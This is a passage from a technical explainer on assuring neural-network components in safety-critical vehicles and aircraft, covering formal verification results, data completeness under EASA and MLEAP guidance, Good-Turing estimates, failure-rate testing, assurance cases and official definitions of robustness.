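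They also wanted the network to be robust, and trained it for Lipschitz robustness. Marabou couldn't handle a limit that depends on the distance between the inputs, so they proved a weaker condition instead:

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L / ε

This is standard robustness with an unusual limit on the change in output, L / ε. In a ball of radius ε, Lipschitz robustness would limit the change to L × ε. The substitute's limit is 1/ε² times as large, which is a million times for ε = 0.001, and it loosens as the ball shrinks.

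With L = 0.01 and ε = 0.00001, the network passed at 100 per cent of the training points, but the limit allowed the output to change by up to 1,000. The steering command that separates pitching up from pitching down is 0.187, so this limit rules out no realistic change. With L = 0.00001 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.01, and 24 per cent of the points passed after robustness training, compared with 17 per cent after ordinary training. Reporting only the first result would make the controller look perfectly robust.

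The network also had to steer downwards whenever the drone was more than a certain distance above the line. Marabou could prove this only for distances of at least 46 after ordinary training and 30 after robustness training. The horizontal position in the model runs only from about 0.5 to 42, and the team aimed to keep the drone within 2 of the line. Kessler and colleagues call the guaranteed region too wide to be useful. Some of the robustness checks timed out even though the network has only 11 hidden neurons.

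CORA proved that the drone with the robustness-trained network is within 2 of the line after 20 seconds. But the proof covers only flights that start with one exact speed, angle, rotation and horizontal position, and at a height between 1.43 and 4.29, because larger sets of starting states made the calculation break down. Even with this restriction, some runs took more than eight hours.

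## Completeness of requirements and data

A verifier can prove only the properties that engineers have written down, and only for the inputs they have described. It can't find a missing requirement or a road condition that nobody listed. Engineers therefore also want evidence of completeness, the claim that nothing relevant is missing. (This is unrelated to the completeness of a verifier.)

A claim of completeness applies to the list of hazards and requirements, to the operating conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), and to the data set. Engineers can measure completeness only for the data set, and they do so by assuming that the ODD is complete.

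### How omissions spread

In the emergency brake example, engineers list the hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian, and write requirements to prevent them. The requirements determine which conditions the ODD has to describe, and the ODD determines which pictures the developers collect. If nobody thinks of deer, the requirements and the ODD may leave out animals, and the data set may contain no deer. A tool that compares the data with the ODD can still report 100 per cent coverage.

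Let W be the conditions that matter for safety in real use, O the conditions in the ODD, and D the conditions in the data. The data are complete for the ODD if D contains everything in O, written O ⊆ D. Safety depends on W ⊆ D, which follows only if the ODD is complete too:

W ⊆ O and O ⊆ D ⇒ W ⊆ D

Counting images can establish that the dataset covers the operational design domain (O ⊆ D), but not that the ODD covers every condition the component will meet in operation (W ⊆ O), because nobody has a list of those conditions to compare with the ODD.

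Engineers can partly check completeness by tracing each hazard to a requirement, each requirement to conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), and each condition to examples in the data. This catches hazards that someone wrote down and later forgot. To find unrecorded hazards, engineers have to rely on accident records, checklists and people who know the job.

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu may provide a real example of an inherited omission. MLEAP, a research project for the European aviation regulator, EASA, studied networks that replace the system's lookup tables. EASA's (2024) slides from a conference on the project describe the table entries as a complete data set. But Werner and colleagues object that MLEAP's six-attribute operational design domain (ODD) omits the aircraft's ability to turn. If they are right, the data can be complete for that ODD and still lack encounters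 that matter, and adding more entries from the same tables wouldn't fix this.

### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is representative if it has the same mix of conditions as the inputs met in use. This is a different property from completeness, and a data set can have either one without the other. Suppose an ODD lists four kinds of weather, and developers can choose between two sets of 1,000 pictures:

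| Weather | Share of real traffic | Equal numbers | Random sample of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 85% | 250 | 851 |
| Rain | 12% | 250 | 120 |
| Fog | 2.9% | 250 | 29 |
| Snow | 0.1% | 250 | 0 |

The set with equal numbers is complete for weather, but a quarter of its pictures show snow, which makes it unrepresentative. The random sample is representative but contains no snow, so it is incomplete. This gap is unsurprising, since the chance that 1,000 random pictures include no snow is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.

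Each set is misleading in a different way. Suppose a network fails on 1 per cent of pictures in clear weather, 2 per cent in rain, 5 per cent in fog and 20 per cent in snow, and its true error rate in traffic is 1.3 per cent. The equal set overestimates this at 7 per cent. The random sample gives a nearly correct 1.2 per cent, but it can't show that the network fails on 20 per cent of snowy pictures.

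The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's final report, describes a necessary trade-off between the two properties, because a network needs extra examples of rare cases to learn them. The conflict is easier to resolve for test data. A tester can measure the error rate for each kind of weather on the equal set, then weight the four rates by their shares of traffic, which gives the correct 1.3 per cent. This works only if the tester knows the shares. The choice is harder for training data, because the mix affects what the network learns.

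Representativeness also depends on the reference population. One of MLEAP's practice data sets contains recordings for comparing a suspect's voice with other recordings in French criminal cases. The target population could be everyone in France over 13 or the people in French prisons. The consortium chose the first for fairness, and found that the data, which are 73 per cent male, contain too many men. Because prisoners are overwhelmingly male, the same recordings would contain too many women if the prison population were the reference.

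### What the European regulator asks for

In objective DM-07 of its March 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, EASA asks applicants to verify their data "throughout the data management process" against the requirements they have set for it. Under this objective, the paper lists possible ways to show that the data is complete, representative, correct and traceable, and that the test data is independent.

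The paper defines a data set as complete if it "sufficiently" covers the whole ODD for the intended application. The applicant's data quality requirements specify what is sufficient. A data set is representative if the "distribution of its key characteristics" is similar to that of the actual inputs. Under DM-07, reviewers have to judge completeness "with respect to the set of requirements and the defined ODD", so the objective doesn't require them to check whether the ODD itself leaves anything out.

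To check that the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into cells and counting the data points in each, as is done to measure coverage of the operating conditions. It also suggests using principal component analysis to find the directions in which the data vary most, then plotting the data along two or three of them. The points should fill the plot evenly, and an empty area may indicate missing examples.

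Such a plot can easily hide a rare condition. A yes-or-no variable that is true for a share p of the data has a variance of p × (1 − p). For day and night in equal numbers, this is 0.25, but for one snowy picture in 1,000 it is about 0.001. If the analysis includes both variables on the same scale, it tends to keep the time of day and drop the snow. Spreading the data evenly also conflicts with representativeness, because a faithful sample of traffic would cluster around ordinary conditions.

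For representativeness, the paper suggests goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the data with a known distribution. The chi-square test, for example, computes

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

With four kinds of weather, a chi-squared value above 7.8 indicates a mismatch at the usual 5 per cent level. The equal set scores about 64,000 and fails. The random sample scores 1.0 and passes, even though it contains no snow. Textbooks advise merging categories with fewer than five expected examples, which here would combine snow with fog and completely hide the missing snow.

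Entropy analysis measures how varied the data are. If pᵢ is the share of category i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 2 bits for the equal set and 0.7 for the random sample. High entropy in weather labels therefore indicates variety, not a match with real traffic. Engineers can also compute entropy from image contents, which EASA says may reveal regions of the data so complex that they probably need more examples.

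EASA acknowledges that simple parameters may not describe images adequately, because nobody can list every possible background. It therefore also describes a distribution discriminator, a function that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. Engineers can test without labels whether this probability is high for data from that distribution and low for other data. However, they have to choose the other data, and the discriminator may still accept kinds they didn't test. For example, it may reject images with snow but accept images with smoke.

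Newer documents from EASA are consistent with this. EASA describes its rule proposal of November 2025 as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A trade publication, Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, quotes the regulator as saying that organisations must define the operational domain and ensure that their data "accurately represent the conditions under which the system will operate". In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. The announcement (EASA, 2026) lists further learning techniques and advanced automation as additions and mentions no change to data completeness.

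### Trying the methods on aviation data

MLEAP tested many of these methods between 2022 and 2024. The consortium consisted of Airbus Protect, the French national metrology laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a company that sells verification software. They worked on three applications:

- transcribing radio instructions from air traffic controllers, despite noise and accents
- finding dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft
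- replacing the ACAS Xu tables for drones with neural networks.

The team found more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for testing. EASA's slides summarise the results:

| Method | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component plot | Collision avoidance | Regular patterns, but a strong imbalance between the possible actions |
| Principal component plot | Aircraft damage | Adding altered copies of pictures made the points denser but spread them over a smaller area |
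| Search for missing combinations | Mostly small practice sets | Finds gaps, but the result depends on a chosen threshold |
| Entropy | Aircraft damage | Altered copies raised it far too much for some labels and hardly at all for others |
| Similarity between samples | Speech | None of four numerical representations of speech captured meaning |
| Neuron coverage | Aircraft damage | Altered copies made no difference to the trends |
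| Confidence near class boundaries | Digits and aircraft damage | A clear pattern for handwritten digits, none for damage |

Such results need considerable interpretation, as the damage pictures show. The slides describe the denser plot as a gain in completeness and the smaller area as a loss of representativeness. But under EASA's guidance, empty areas suggest incomplete data, so the same plot could equally indicate a loss of completeness. Altered copies of a picture also show the same dent as the original, so they can't add a kind of damage that nobody photographed.

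The dataset had 3,659 training pictures and 522 test pictures of dents, but only 28 and 3 of lightning strikes. A detector that misses half of all lightning strikes would still have a one in eight chance of finding all three in the test set. Three pictures are therefore too few to confirm that a detector meets the project's target of 95 per cent accuracy for lightning damage.

Both men and women speak in the radio recordings, so the data are complete for gender in the simplest sense. However, women speak in 25 per cent of the recordings, compared with a reference figure of 4.9 per cent for pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians together. Women's share is 5.6 per cent among pilots, close to the reference of about 5 per cent, but 49.5 per cent among controllers, against a reference of 20 per cent. The MLEAP Consortium found no reference figures for accents, so they couldn't judge the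 mix. They present these figures to demonstrate the method, not to judge the data, because they had no experts from each field to choose the categories.

The collision-avoidance data illustrate the need for such experts. The team sorted 94 million table entries by the distance between the aircraft, using four ranges that they had chosen arbitrarily:

| Distance | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 ft | 2.56% |
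| 501 to 1,000 ft | 2.56% |
| 1,001 to 2,000 ft | 0% |
| Over 2,000 ft | 94.87% |

The report concludes that the ranges were unsuitable and that experts should set them before anyone looks at the data. It also scores the data as containing all four ranges, although one of them is empty. The two nearest ranges each hold exactly one thirty-ninth of the entries. This suggests that the tables contain 39 distances, each equally often, and that one distance falls in each of these two ranges. If so, the percentages reflect how the designers spaced the tables, not how often aircraft come that close.

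The consortium found that most methods were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness, so it was hard to get direct figures for either. It had identified more than fifteen factors that influence them, such as the intended level of performance and how people label the data. No method isolated the effect of any one factor, and every method required rigorous expert analysis. The search for missing combinations came closest to measuring completeness, but it suits data with a few named attributes better than pictures or speech.

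The report therefore recommends combining several methods, some before training and some after. Developers can use the ODD to decide what data to collect, and the trained network's errors to decide where to collect more. As a first step, the consortium would ask developers to document which methods they used and why, so that experts can judge whether the approach was sound.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

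A data set also contains some evidence about its own gaps. If many situations occurred only once, there are probably others that happened not to occur at all. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If N is the number of observations and N₁ the number of types that occurred exactly once, then

chance that the next observation is a new type ≈ N₁ / N

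Suppose a test fleet records 10,000 driving situations, and 50 types of situation appear only once. The chance that the next situation belongs to a new type is then about 50/10,000, or 0.5 per cent.

An observation picked at random from the 10,000 is new compared with the other 9,999 only if it is the sole example of its type. This is true of 50 observations, or 0.5%, so the next observation on the road should be of a new type about 0.5% of the time.

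Half a per cent is high for a car, because a car that meets 200 situations a day would at first meet about one new type a day. The estimate doesn't give the number of missing types, which would be about 50 if each had a probability of one in 10,000 and about 5,000 if each had a probability of one in a million. It also doesn't account for how much each type matters to safety, so it doesn't distinguish an unusual billboard from a child on a sledge.

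Driving researchers already look for gaps of this kind. De Gelder and colleagues, for example, use their catalogue of scenario categories to check existing recordings. The Good-Turing estimate instead predicts how likely the next recording is to contain something new.

The prediction assumes, among other things, that the observations are independent, which consecutive video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 frames cover less than six minutes, and a situation that lasts three seconds fills 90 of them. Hardly any type of situation occurs in exactly one frame, so the estimate is close to zero after six minutes of driving. Engineers have to count separate encounters instead of frames.

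The next observation must also come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Data from a fleet that drives only in summer may give a very low estimate, but that estimate doesn't apply to winter driving.

The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide situations into types. It is 100 per cent if they describe situations in such detail that no two are alike, because N₁ then equals N, and zero if they put everything into a few broad types. They should therefore fix the types before counting, and choose them so that situations of one type are about equally difficult for the component.

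A small data set can't show that new types are very rare. With 10,000 observations, the lowest nonzero estimate of their rate is one in 10,000. An estimate of zero means only that no type occurred exactly once, and rarer types may still exist. To argue that new types appear less than once in a million encounters, engineers need records of well over a million encounters.

### Whether anyone can prove completeness

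A component that works on public roads operates in an open world, where nobody controls or can list everything that may happen. To prove that its operational design domain (ODD) is complete, engineers would have to compare it with a list of all the conditions that matter. If they had such a list, they would have used it as the ODD. Listing more hazards can't confirm that the ODD is complete, because a single unlisted one would refute the claim. The world also changes, so a list that was complete before electric scooters became common would have been incomplete a few years later.

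The MLEAP Consortium similarly notes that an objective estimate of data completeness "requires knowing the exact extent and distributions of the phenomena to observe". A finite lookup table meets this condition, since a program can compare the data with it entry by entry. A street does not, because the full range and distribution of what can happen there are unknown.

The usual reply is to claim only that the data or tests are complete for a stated ODD. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) show how engineers could demonstrate this for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They note that EASA requires test data to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" but doesn't specify how to demonstrate that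 level.

Their method first combines similar parameters where possible and works out how the others depend on each other. It then removes combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety,

(combinations in B with at least one data point) / (all combinations in B) = 1

If the result is below 1, the tool lists the missing combinations, and engineers run new simulations to fill them.

Physics justifies many of the removals. In the case study, each aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so the difference in altitude can shrink by at most 533 feet in five seconds. Two aircraft that are 1,500 feet apart in altitude and five seconds from their closest approach therefore can't collide, so that combination doesn't need testing. Stefani and colleagues report that such rules removed about 60 per cent of the combinations without losing any that matter for safety. This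 partly solves the problem of impossible cells that Werner and colleagues found in their tables.

Removing combinations merely because they are unlikely is more doubtful. The claim of completeness then excludes rare events, which may be the ones that cause accidents. Stefani and colleagues would allow this only if the certification authority agrees.

The choice of bins also limits the claim. The full division in the case study has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 combinations, or about 55 million, but the database has 1.97 million records. An adjusted division puts all vertical rates of the other aircraft into one bin. This makes the task manageable, but a single record with any vertical rate then counts as covering them all. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

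Developers can also make the claim true by narrowing the ODD. One of MLEAP's practice datasets of plant pictures contains 4 of the 281 weed species in its target population. The consortium suggest that the data could still serve a system that detects only the plants the data represent well enough. But the other species still grow in the field, so someone has to ensure that the system isn't used where they matter or that it recognises when a plant is outside its ODD.

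Detecting that a system has left its operational design domain (ODD) is easier for conditions that the ODD explicitly excludes than for those it doesn't mention. If the ODD excludes snow, engineers can add a temperature sensor or a snow detector that switches the system off. If nobody thought of deer, no rule mentions them, and a car facing a deer on a clear, dry road still passes every ODD check.

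Monitoring during operation is meant to reveal such omissions. According to Halldale, the rules EASA proposed in 2025 would require organisations to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can trace. The component wouldn't be allowed to learn in service, so developers would have to add new situations to the data and release an update through a controlled process. They could also use the records to revise the ODD and recalculate the Good-Turing estimate under real conditions.

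Monitoring works only if someone or something notices the problem. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in the same article that an AI system may stop giving answers at the limits of its ODD, or produce invented ones without alerting the user. An invented answer may look normal in the records until it contributes to an incident. Monitoring also can't protect the people in the first encounter with an unlisted hazard. The rest of the system has to protect them, for example with a radar that makes the car brake for any large object in its path, whether or not the camera network recognises it.

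## From measured properties to a decision to accept a component

Suppose a developer reports that the tests of a pedestrian detector cover 90 per cent of the pairs of operating conditions, and that a verifier has proved the detector robust at 95 per cent of the test pictures. A safety engineer cannot work out from either figure how often the car will hit someone. The missing 10 per cent of pairs might make up a thousandth of all driving or a third of it. The robustness proof may guarantee only that the label stays the same, even if it is wrong.

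To use such figures, engineers need a limit on dangerous failures and an argument that connects the measurements to that limit.

### Deriving a limit from a hazard

The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. They consider a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. Engineers then divide the tolerable risk among the system's components.

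Perception networks fall far short of the usual limits on failure rates. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 per cent is excellent on ImageNet, whereas safety standards limit critical subsystems to failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". However, the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is per picture and engineers usually state the second per hour. At 30 pictures a second, 5 per cent means 5,400 wrong answers an hour. Most of these wouldn't cause an accident, so the real gap depends on how errors affect the rest of the system.

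Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, trace this path for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They begin with a hazard and operability study, in which engineers ask what happens if a value in each data flow is wrong, late or missing. For example, a wrong label from the object detector can bring the vehicle too close to a pipeline. They then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to each hazard.

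A small fault tree for the emergency brake shows how this yields a limit. Suppose the car fails to brake for a pedestrian if the camera network and a radar both miss the person, or if the brake itself fails. If these failures are independent,

P(no braking) ≈ p_camera × p_radar + p_brake

Suppose the tolerable probability is one in 100,000 encounters. If the radar misses one pedestrian in 100 and the brake fails once in a million encounters, the network may miss at most nine pedestrians in 10,000. But if slush covers both sensors in one encounter in 10,000, that alone is ten times the tolerable probability, however well the network performs in clean conditions.

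The calculation must also start from a tolerable probability. Dong and colleagues list several principles for choosing it, such as the French requirement that a new railway system be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they suggest matching human divers and remote operators, but they warn that records of human performance may be lacking, and they don't arrive at a number in their case study.

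### How much failure-free testing is enough

Suppose the brake's network passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the largest p that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Engineers therefore need about 3,300 encounters without a miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that the network misses at most nine pedestrians in 10,000. One miss raises the requirement to about 5,300 encounters.

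Very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate by testing. Showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years to accumulate them.

The 95 per cent refers to the test procedure. A network exactly at the limit passes one time in 20, so a developer who keeps retraining and retesting unsuitable networks will eventually produce one that passes. The calculation requires that the tests are independent, that they come from the same mix of conditions as real use, and that someone notices every failure.

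### Weighting failures by use

Engineers call the mix of inputs in real use the operational profile. Suppose a component fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs in conditions that make up 99 per cent of operation, and on 10 per cent in the remaining conditions. Its overall failure rate is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199

The rare conditions make up 1 per cent of operation but cause half of all failures.

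Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the operational profile with local robustness. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network gets wrong. The result, λ, is the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. The method has four steps:

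1. Choose cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from operating data how often inputs fall in each cell.
3. Draw random inputs from the cell and count the errors.
4. Add up the weighted error rates and calculate the uncertainty.

A robustness proof can replace the random sampling in step 3 where it covers the cell and guarantees the correct label.

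The cells are easy to list for points in a square, where Zhao and colleagues used 62,500 of them. Pictures have far too many, so they compressed the pictures with an autoencoder and examined only the most frequent cells in the compressed space. They obtained the following results:

| Data | Test error | Average error over cells | Error weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
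| Handwritten digits | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

Zhao and colleagues consider the weighted figure more trustworthy than the test error because it uses many more tests. However, if the test data represent real use, as the model assumes, both figures estimate the same probability and shouldn't differ by a factor of about three. The model also assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, so the CIFAR-10 figure may be too high because it includes many noisy pictures that no camera would take. For the points in a square, the figure may be too low, because where a cell contains no labelled data, the method takes the network's majority answer as correct and so counts a consistently wrong network as right.

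The stated uncertainty also looks too small. For the points, the paper reports an error of 0.4891 per cent with a 97.5 per cent upper limit of 0.4899 per cent. Its formula and printed variance give an upper limit of about 0.88 per cent. Either the variance column contains standard deviations or the calculation left out a square root.

Dong and colleagues extended the model to choose cells at random and used it to compare training methods. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate for digits, CIFAR-10 and the underwater vehicle. On a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, it reduced average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81 and, judging by the estimates, may have made the robot less reliable.

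### Errors with different consequences

A failure rate counts all errors equally unless engineers separate the dangerous ones. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than misreading it as 70 mph.

The distance at which a network misses a pedestrian also matters. A car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes firmly. If the network misses a pedestrian at 80 metres, the car takes more than 100 more pictures before it has to brake. If the network misses one at 21 metres, the next picture may come too late for the car to stop. Suppose network A misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, all beyond 60 metres, and network B misses 20, all within 25 metres. B is far more dangerous, even though it detects 99.8 per cent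 of pedestrians and A detects 99.0 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues propose weighting each kind of confusion by its severity. They give the highest penalty to mistaking a pedestrian for background, followed by mistaking a vehicle for background. Mistaking background for a pedestrian gets one of the lowest penalties. But on a motorway this error could make the car brake hard in front of a lorry, so one set of weights may not suit every situation.

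### Testing the whole system

In closed-loop evaluation, the network's outputs control a real or simulated car, and the car's movement determines the next image. Tests on stored images are open-loop, because the network's outputs don't affect the next image. These tests can't show, for instance, that a small steering error leads to an unfamiliar view and then to a larger error.

The National Academies distinguish evaluating a model from evaluating the integrated system in its environment. They call methods for evaluating the integrated system "largely a green field", with little guidance in research, standards or engineering practice.

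Hawkins and colleagues recommend several kinds of integration test, each with gaps. A simulator safely lets the system's outputs affect its later inputs, but may reproduce friction or sensor noise poorly. In a shadow deployment, the new system runs in the real environment while an established one stays in control. The inputs are realistic, but the new system's mistakes don't affect what happens next.

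The rest of the system can compensate for some errors. In one example, a pedestrian detector is meant to be right on 80 per cent of pictures. Because it can't be right on every one, the car uses the majority answer over a series of pictures. If the errors were independent, the majority answer over five pictures would be right 94 per cent of the time. But consecutive pictures show the same person in the same dark coat, so the detector is likely to repeat its errors. If it always gets either all five right or all five wrong, the majority is still right only 80 per cent of the time.

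A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the conditions the safety evidence depends on still hold. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose pedestrian detector is only meant for daylight. The car measures the light level and hands control to the driver when it gets too low. The driver is then the fallback, so engineers have to include the driver's reaction time and possible inattention in the hazard analysis.

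Cheng and colleagues' toolbox, nn-dependability-kit, includes a monitor that records which neurons are on and off together during training and raises a warning when a new input produces an unfamiliar pattern. It can miss errors when the pattern is familiar. In the example network, the inputs (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) both switch on both hidden neurons but get different labels. If training included that pattern, the monitor accepts both labels, even if one is wrong.

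A monitor that catches 90 per cent of dangerous errors reduces them tenfold only if the fallback works every time the monitor catches one. Engineers also need to measure the catch rate on errors like those that occur in use.

### Building an argument from metrics

Safety engineers combine this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Many draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, which divides a main claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. The diagram also records assumptions and the reasons for each division.

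In 2018, Cheng and colleagues proposed metrics for four properties of a neural network: robustness, interpretability, completeness and correctness. Their measure of robustness applies several changes Tᵢ to each of N pictures, such as rotation or an adversarial attack, and averages the worst effect on the network's output f:

M = (1/N) Σₓ minᵢ [f(Tᵢ(x)) − f(x)]

In one picture, the worst change lowers the probability of "car" from 0.91 to 0.69, which contributes −0.22.

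One way to assess interpretability is to cover one part of the picture at a time and mark the places where this sharply reduces the network's confidence. In an example with a pedestrian, only five of the nine marked places lie on the person. The network therefore relied heavily on the background and might miss the same person in a different setting.

Their later toolbox paper attaches such metrics to a goal-structured argument. The main claim is that the network functions correctly, and it branches by phase:

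| Phase | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Labels are correct and the data cover all operating scenarios | Scenario coverage |
| Training | The network performs well in each scenario and for understandable reasons | Error rates, interpretability metrics |
| Testing | Performance withstands known disturbances, and the network meets any formal specification | Robustness metric, formal proof |
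| Operation | The system warns when training doesn't support a decision | Neuron monitor |

Cheng and colleagues studied a network that selects which vehicle a car's cruise control should follow. Its input has slots for up to ten detected vehicles. They proved that the network never selects an empty slot, but not that it selects the right vehicle.

The argument organises the evidence but sets no pass mark for any metric. For example, it does not relate having five of nine places marked to a number of missed pedestrians. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram may be incomplete and offer it as a starting point that can be extended.

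### Starting from the hazards

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, starts with the hazards of the whole system. Its first version has six stages, which Hawkins and colleagues illustrate partly with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

1. Engineers assign a safety requirement to the component. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
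2. They translate this into measurable requirements. Performance requirements include detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and locating them to within five pixels. Robustness requirements say that the detector must cope with the expected lighting and with any pose.
3. They specify and collect data to match, such as pictures from all times of day.
4. Developers train the network, test it and record the reasons for their choices.
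5. Independent verifiers test it on data the developers haven't had access to, prove formal properties, or do both.
6. Engineers integrate the network into the system, test the whole and set up monitoring.

Each stage produces part of the assurance case, and a failed check can send the team back to an earlier stage.

This order gives robustness results a clear role, because someone has to justify why the proven property represents the safety requirement. As Hawkins and colleagues note, a proof that a component is robust to small pixel changes is little help with a requirement about rain. It could, however, support a requirement about small sensor errors.

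AMLAS doesn't specify what level of performance is enough. The example gives no reason why 0.93 is safe, and if the figure applies to whole encounters, the car could miss seven people in 100. The method takes the acceptable risk from the system's safety process and explicitly assumes that the requirements assigned to the component are correct. A fault tree like the one for the brake could be used to derive the required performance level.

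### Weak links in assurance cases

Small doubts add up in a long argument, even one that looks convincing. Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, and engineers are 95 per cent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 99 per cent confidence in each claim, it would be about 90 per cent, but experts can rarely justify choosing 99 per cent over 95. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an "illusion of rigor".

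Unstated assumptions are harder to find than low measured values, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) argues that overlooking such assumptions can lead to false confidence. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it, such as "the test pictures contain no wet roads". Without a systematic method, reviewers tend to look for evidence that confirms the claim, and what they find depends on their expertise. The paper classifies known defeaters to guide the search.

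*Defeater Cards* adds a written record of each defeater's rationale, assumptions and possible impact. The record is most useful when the team dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer can check why, but it can't help with defeaters that nobody thought of.

Language models could widen the search for defeaters. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) asks a model to review an assurance case and list defeaters, but lets it skip the list if it finds no issues and explain why the case is perfect instead. A reviewer might not notice an unwritten assumption, so it would be safer to always require the search.

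Assurance 2.0, a framework described in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), is another reply to the critics. It carries uncertainty from the evidence through the argument and has engineers challenge and revise the case. They can narrow the main claim, for example from "detects pedestrians" to "detects pedestrians in daylight". They can also combine different arguments for the same claim, so that the claim depends on fewer assumptions.

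Combining arguments helps only if they don't share the same weakness. If a statistical test and a formal proof both rely on an operational design domain that omits deer, neither covers a deer on the road. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore advises against pooling evidence without considering dependence, common causes of failure and differences in the conditions each piece of evidence covers.

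The same paper recommends that the case name the exact version of the system and model, the tasks and conditions it covers, and the changes that require a new assessment. Retraining is one such change, because the 3,300 failure-free encounters apply only to the old weights and the retrained network may fail on different pedestrians.

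## How properties and metrics are being agreed

A developer can persuade a regulator with an assurance case only if both mean the same thing by "robust" and accept the same ways of measuring it. They don't agree yet. Standards bodies, lawmakers and aviation authorities define robustness differently, and the joint American and European standard for machine learning in aviation is still a draft.

### What official texts mean by robustness

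ISO and IEC have published two parts of a series titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. The first (2021) is a technical report that surveys ways to measure robustness, and the second (2023) is a standard on using mathematical proof to assess it. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems. The MLEAP Consortium describes how EASA uses the word "robustness".

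| Source | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software engineering | Robustness | Correct function despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions |
| ISO/IEC, 2021 | Robustness | Ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" |
| ISO/IEC, 2023 | Stability | Extent to which "the output of a neural network remains the same" when inputs change |
| MLEAP Consortium, on EASA's usage | Robustness | Coping with changed inputs, "including edge cases, corner cases, outliers, out-of-distribution, or even adversarial cases" |
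| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness | Resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment |

Under the 2021 definition, a component is robust if it maintains its level of performance, however low that level is. Suppose detector A finds 99 per cent of pedestrians in clear weather and 93 per cent in fog, while detector B finds 80 and 79 per cent. B is more robust by this definition because its performance drops less, but it misses three times as many pedestrians in fog. A does better under the conventional definition, which requires correct function.

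No system can maintain its performance under "any circumstances". A network that detects people in camera images, for example, can't do so when mud covers the lens. In practice, ISO/IEC ask developers to first state how robust the system needs to be and which metrics they will use to show it. They call robustness evaluation "case-specific" because different organisations need different goals.

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to the whole system. It mentions backup plans as a way to achieve robustness, so a radar that stops the car when the camera network fails would count, even though the radar doesn't make the network itself more stable. The Act deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity instead of robustness. It requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but doesn't set a number, and it leaves the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

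### Stable outputs and stable performance

Under ISO/IEC's 2023 standard, an engineer can ask a closed question about stability, which is whether the output stays within a limit set in advance, or an open one, which is what the largest set of inputs is over which the output is stable. For the example network at (1, 0.5), a closed question is whether the label is constant for ε = 0.4, which it is. If the engineer instead asks how large ε can be while the label stays constant, the answer is any value below 0.5.

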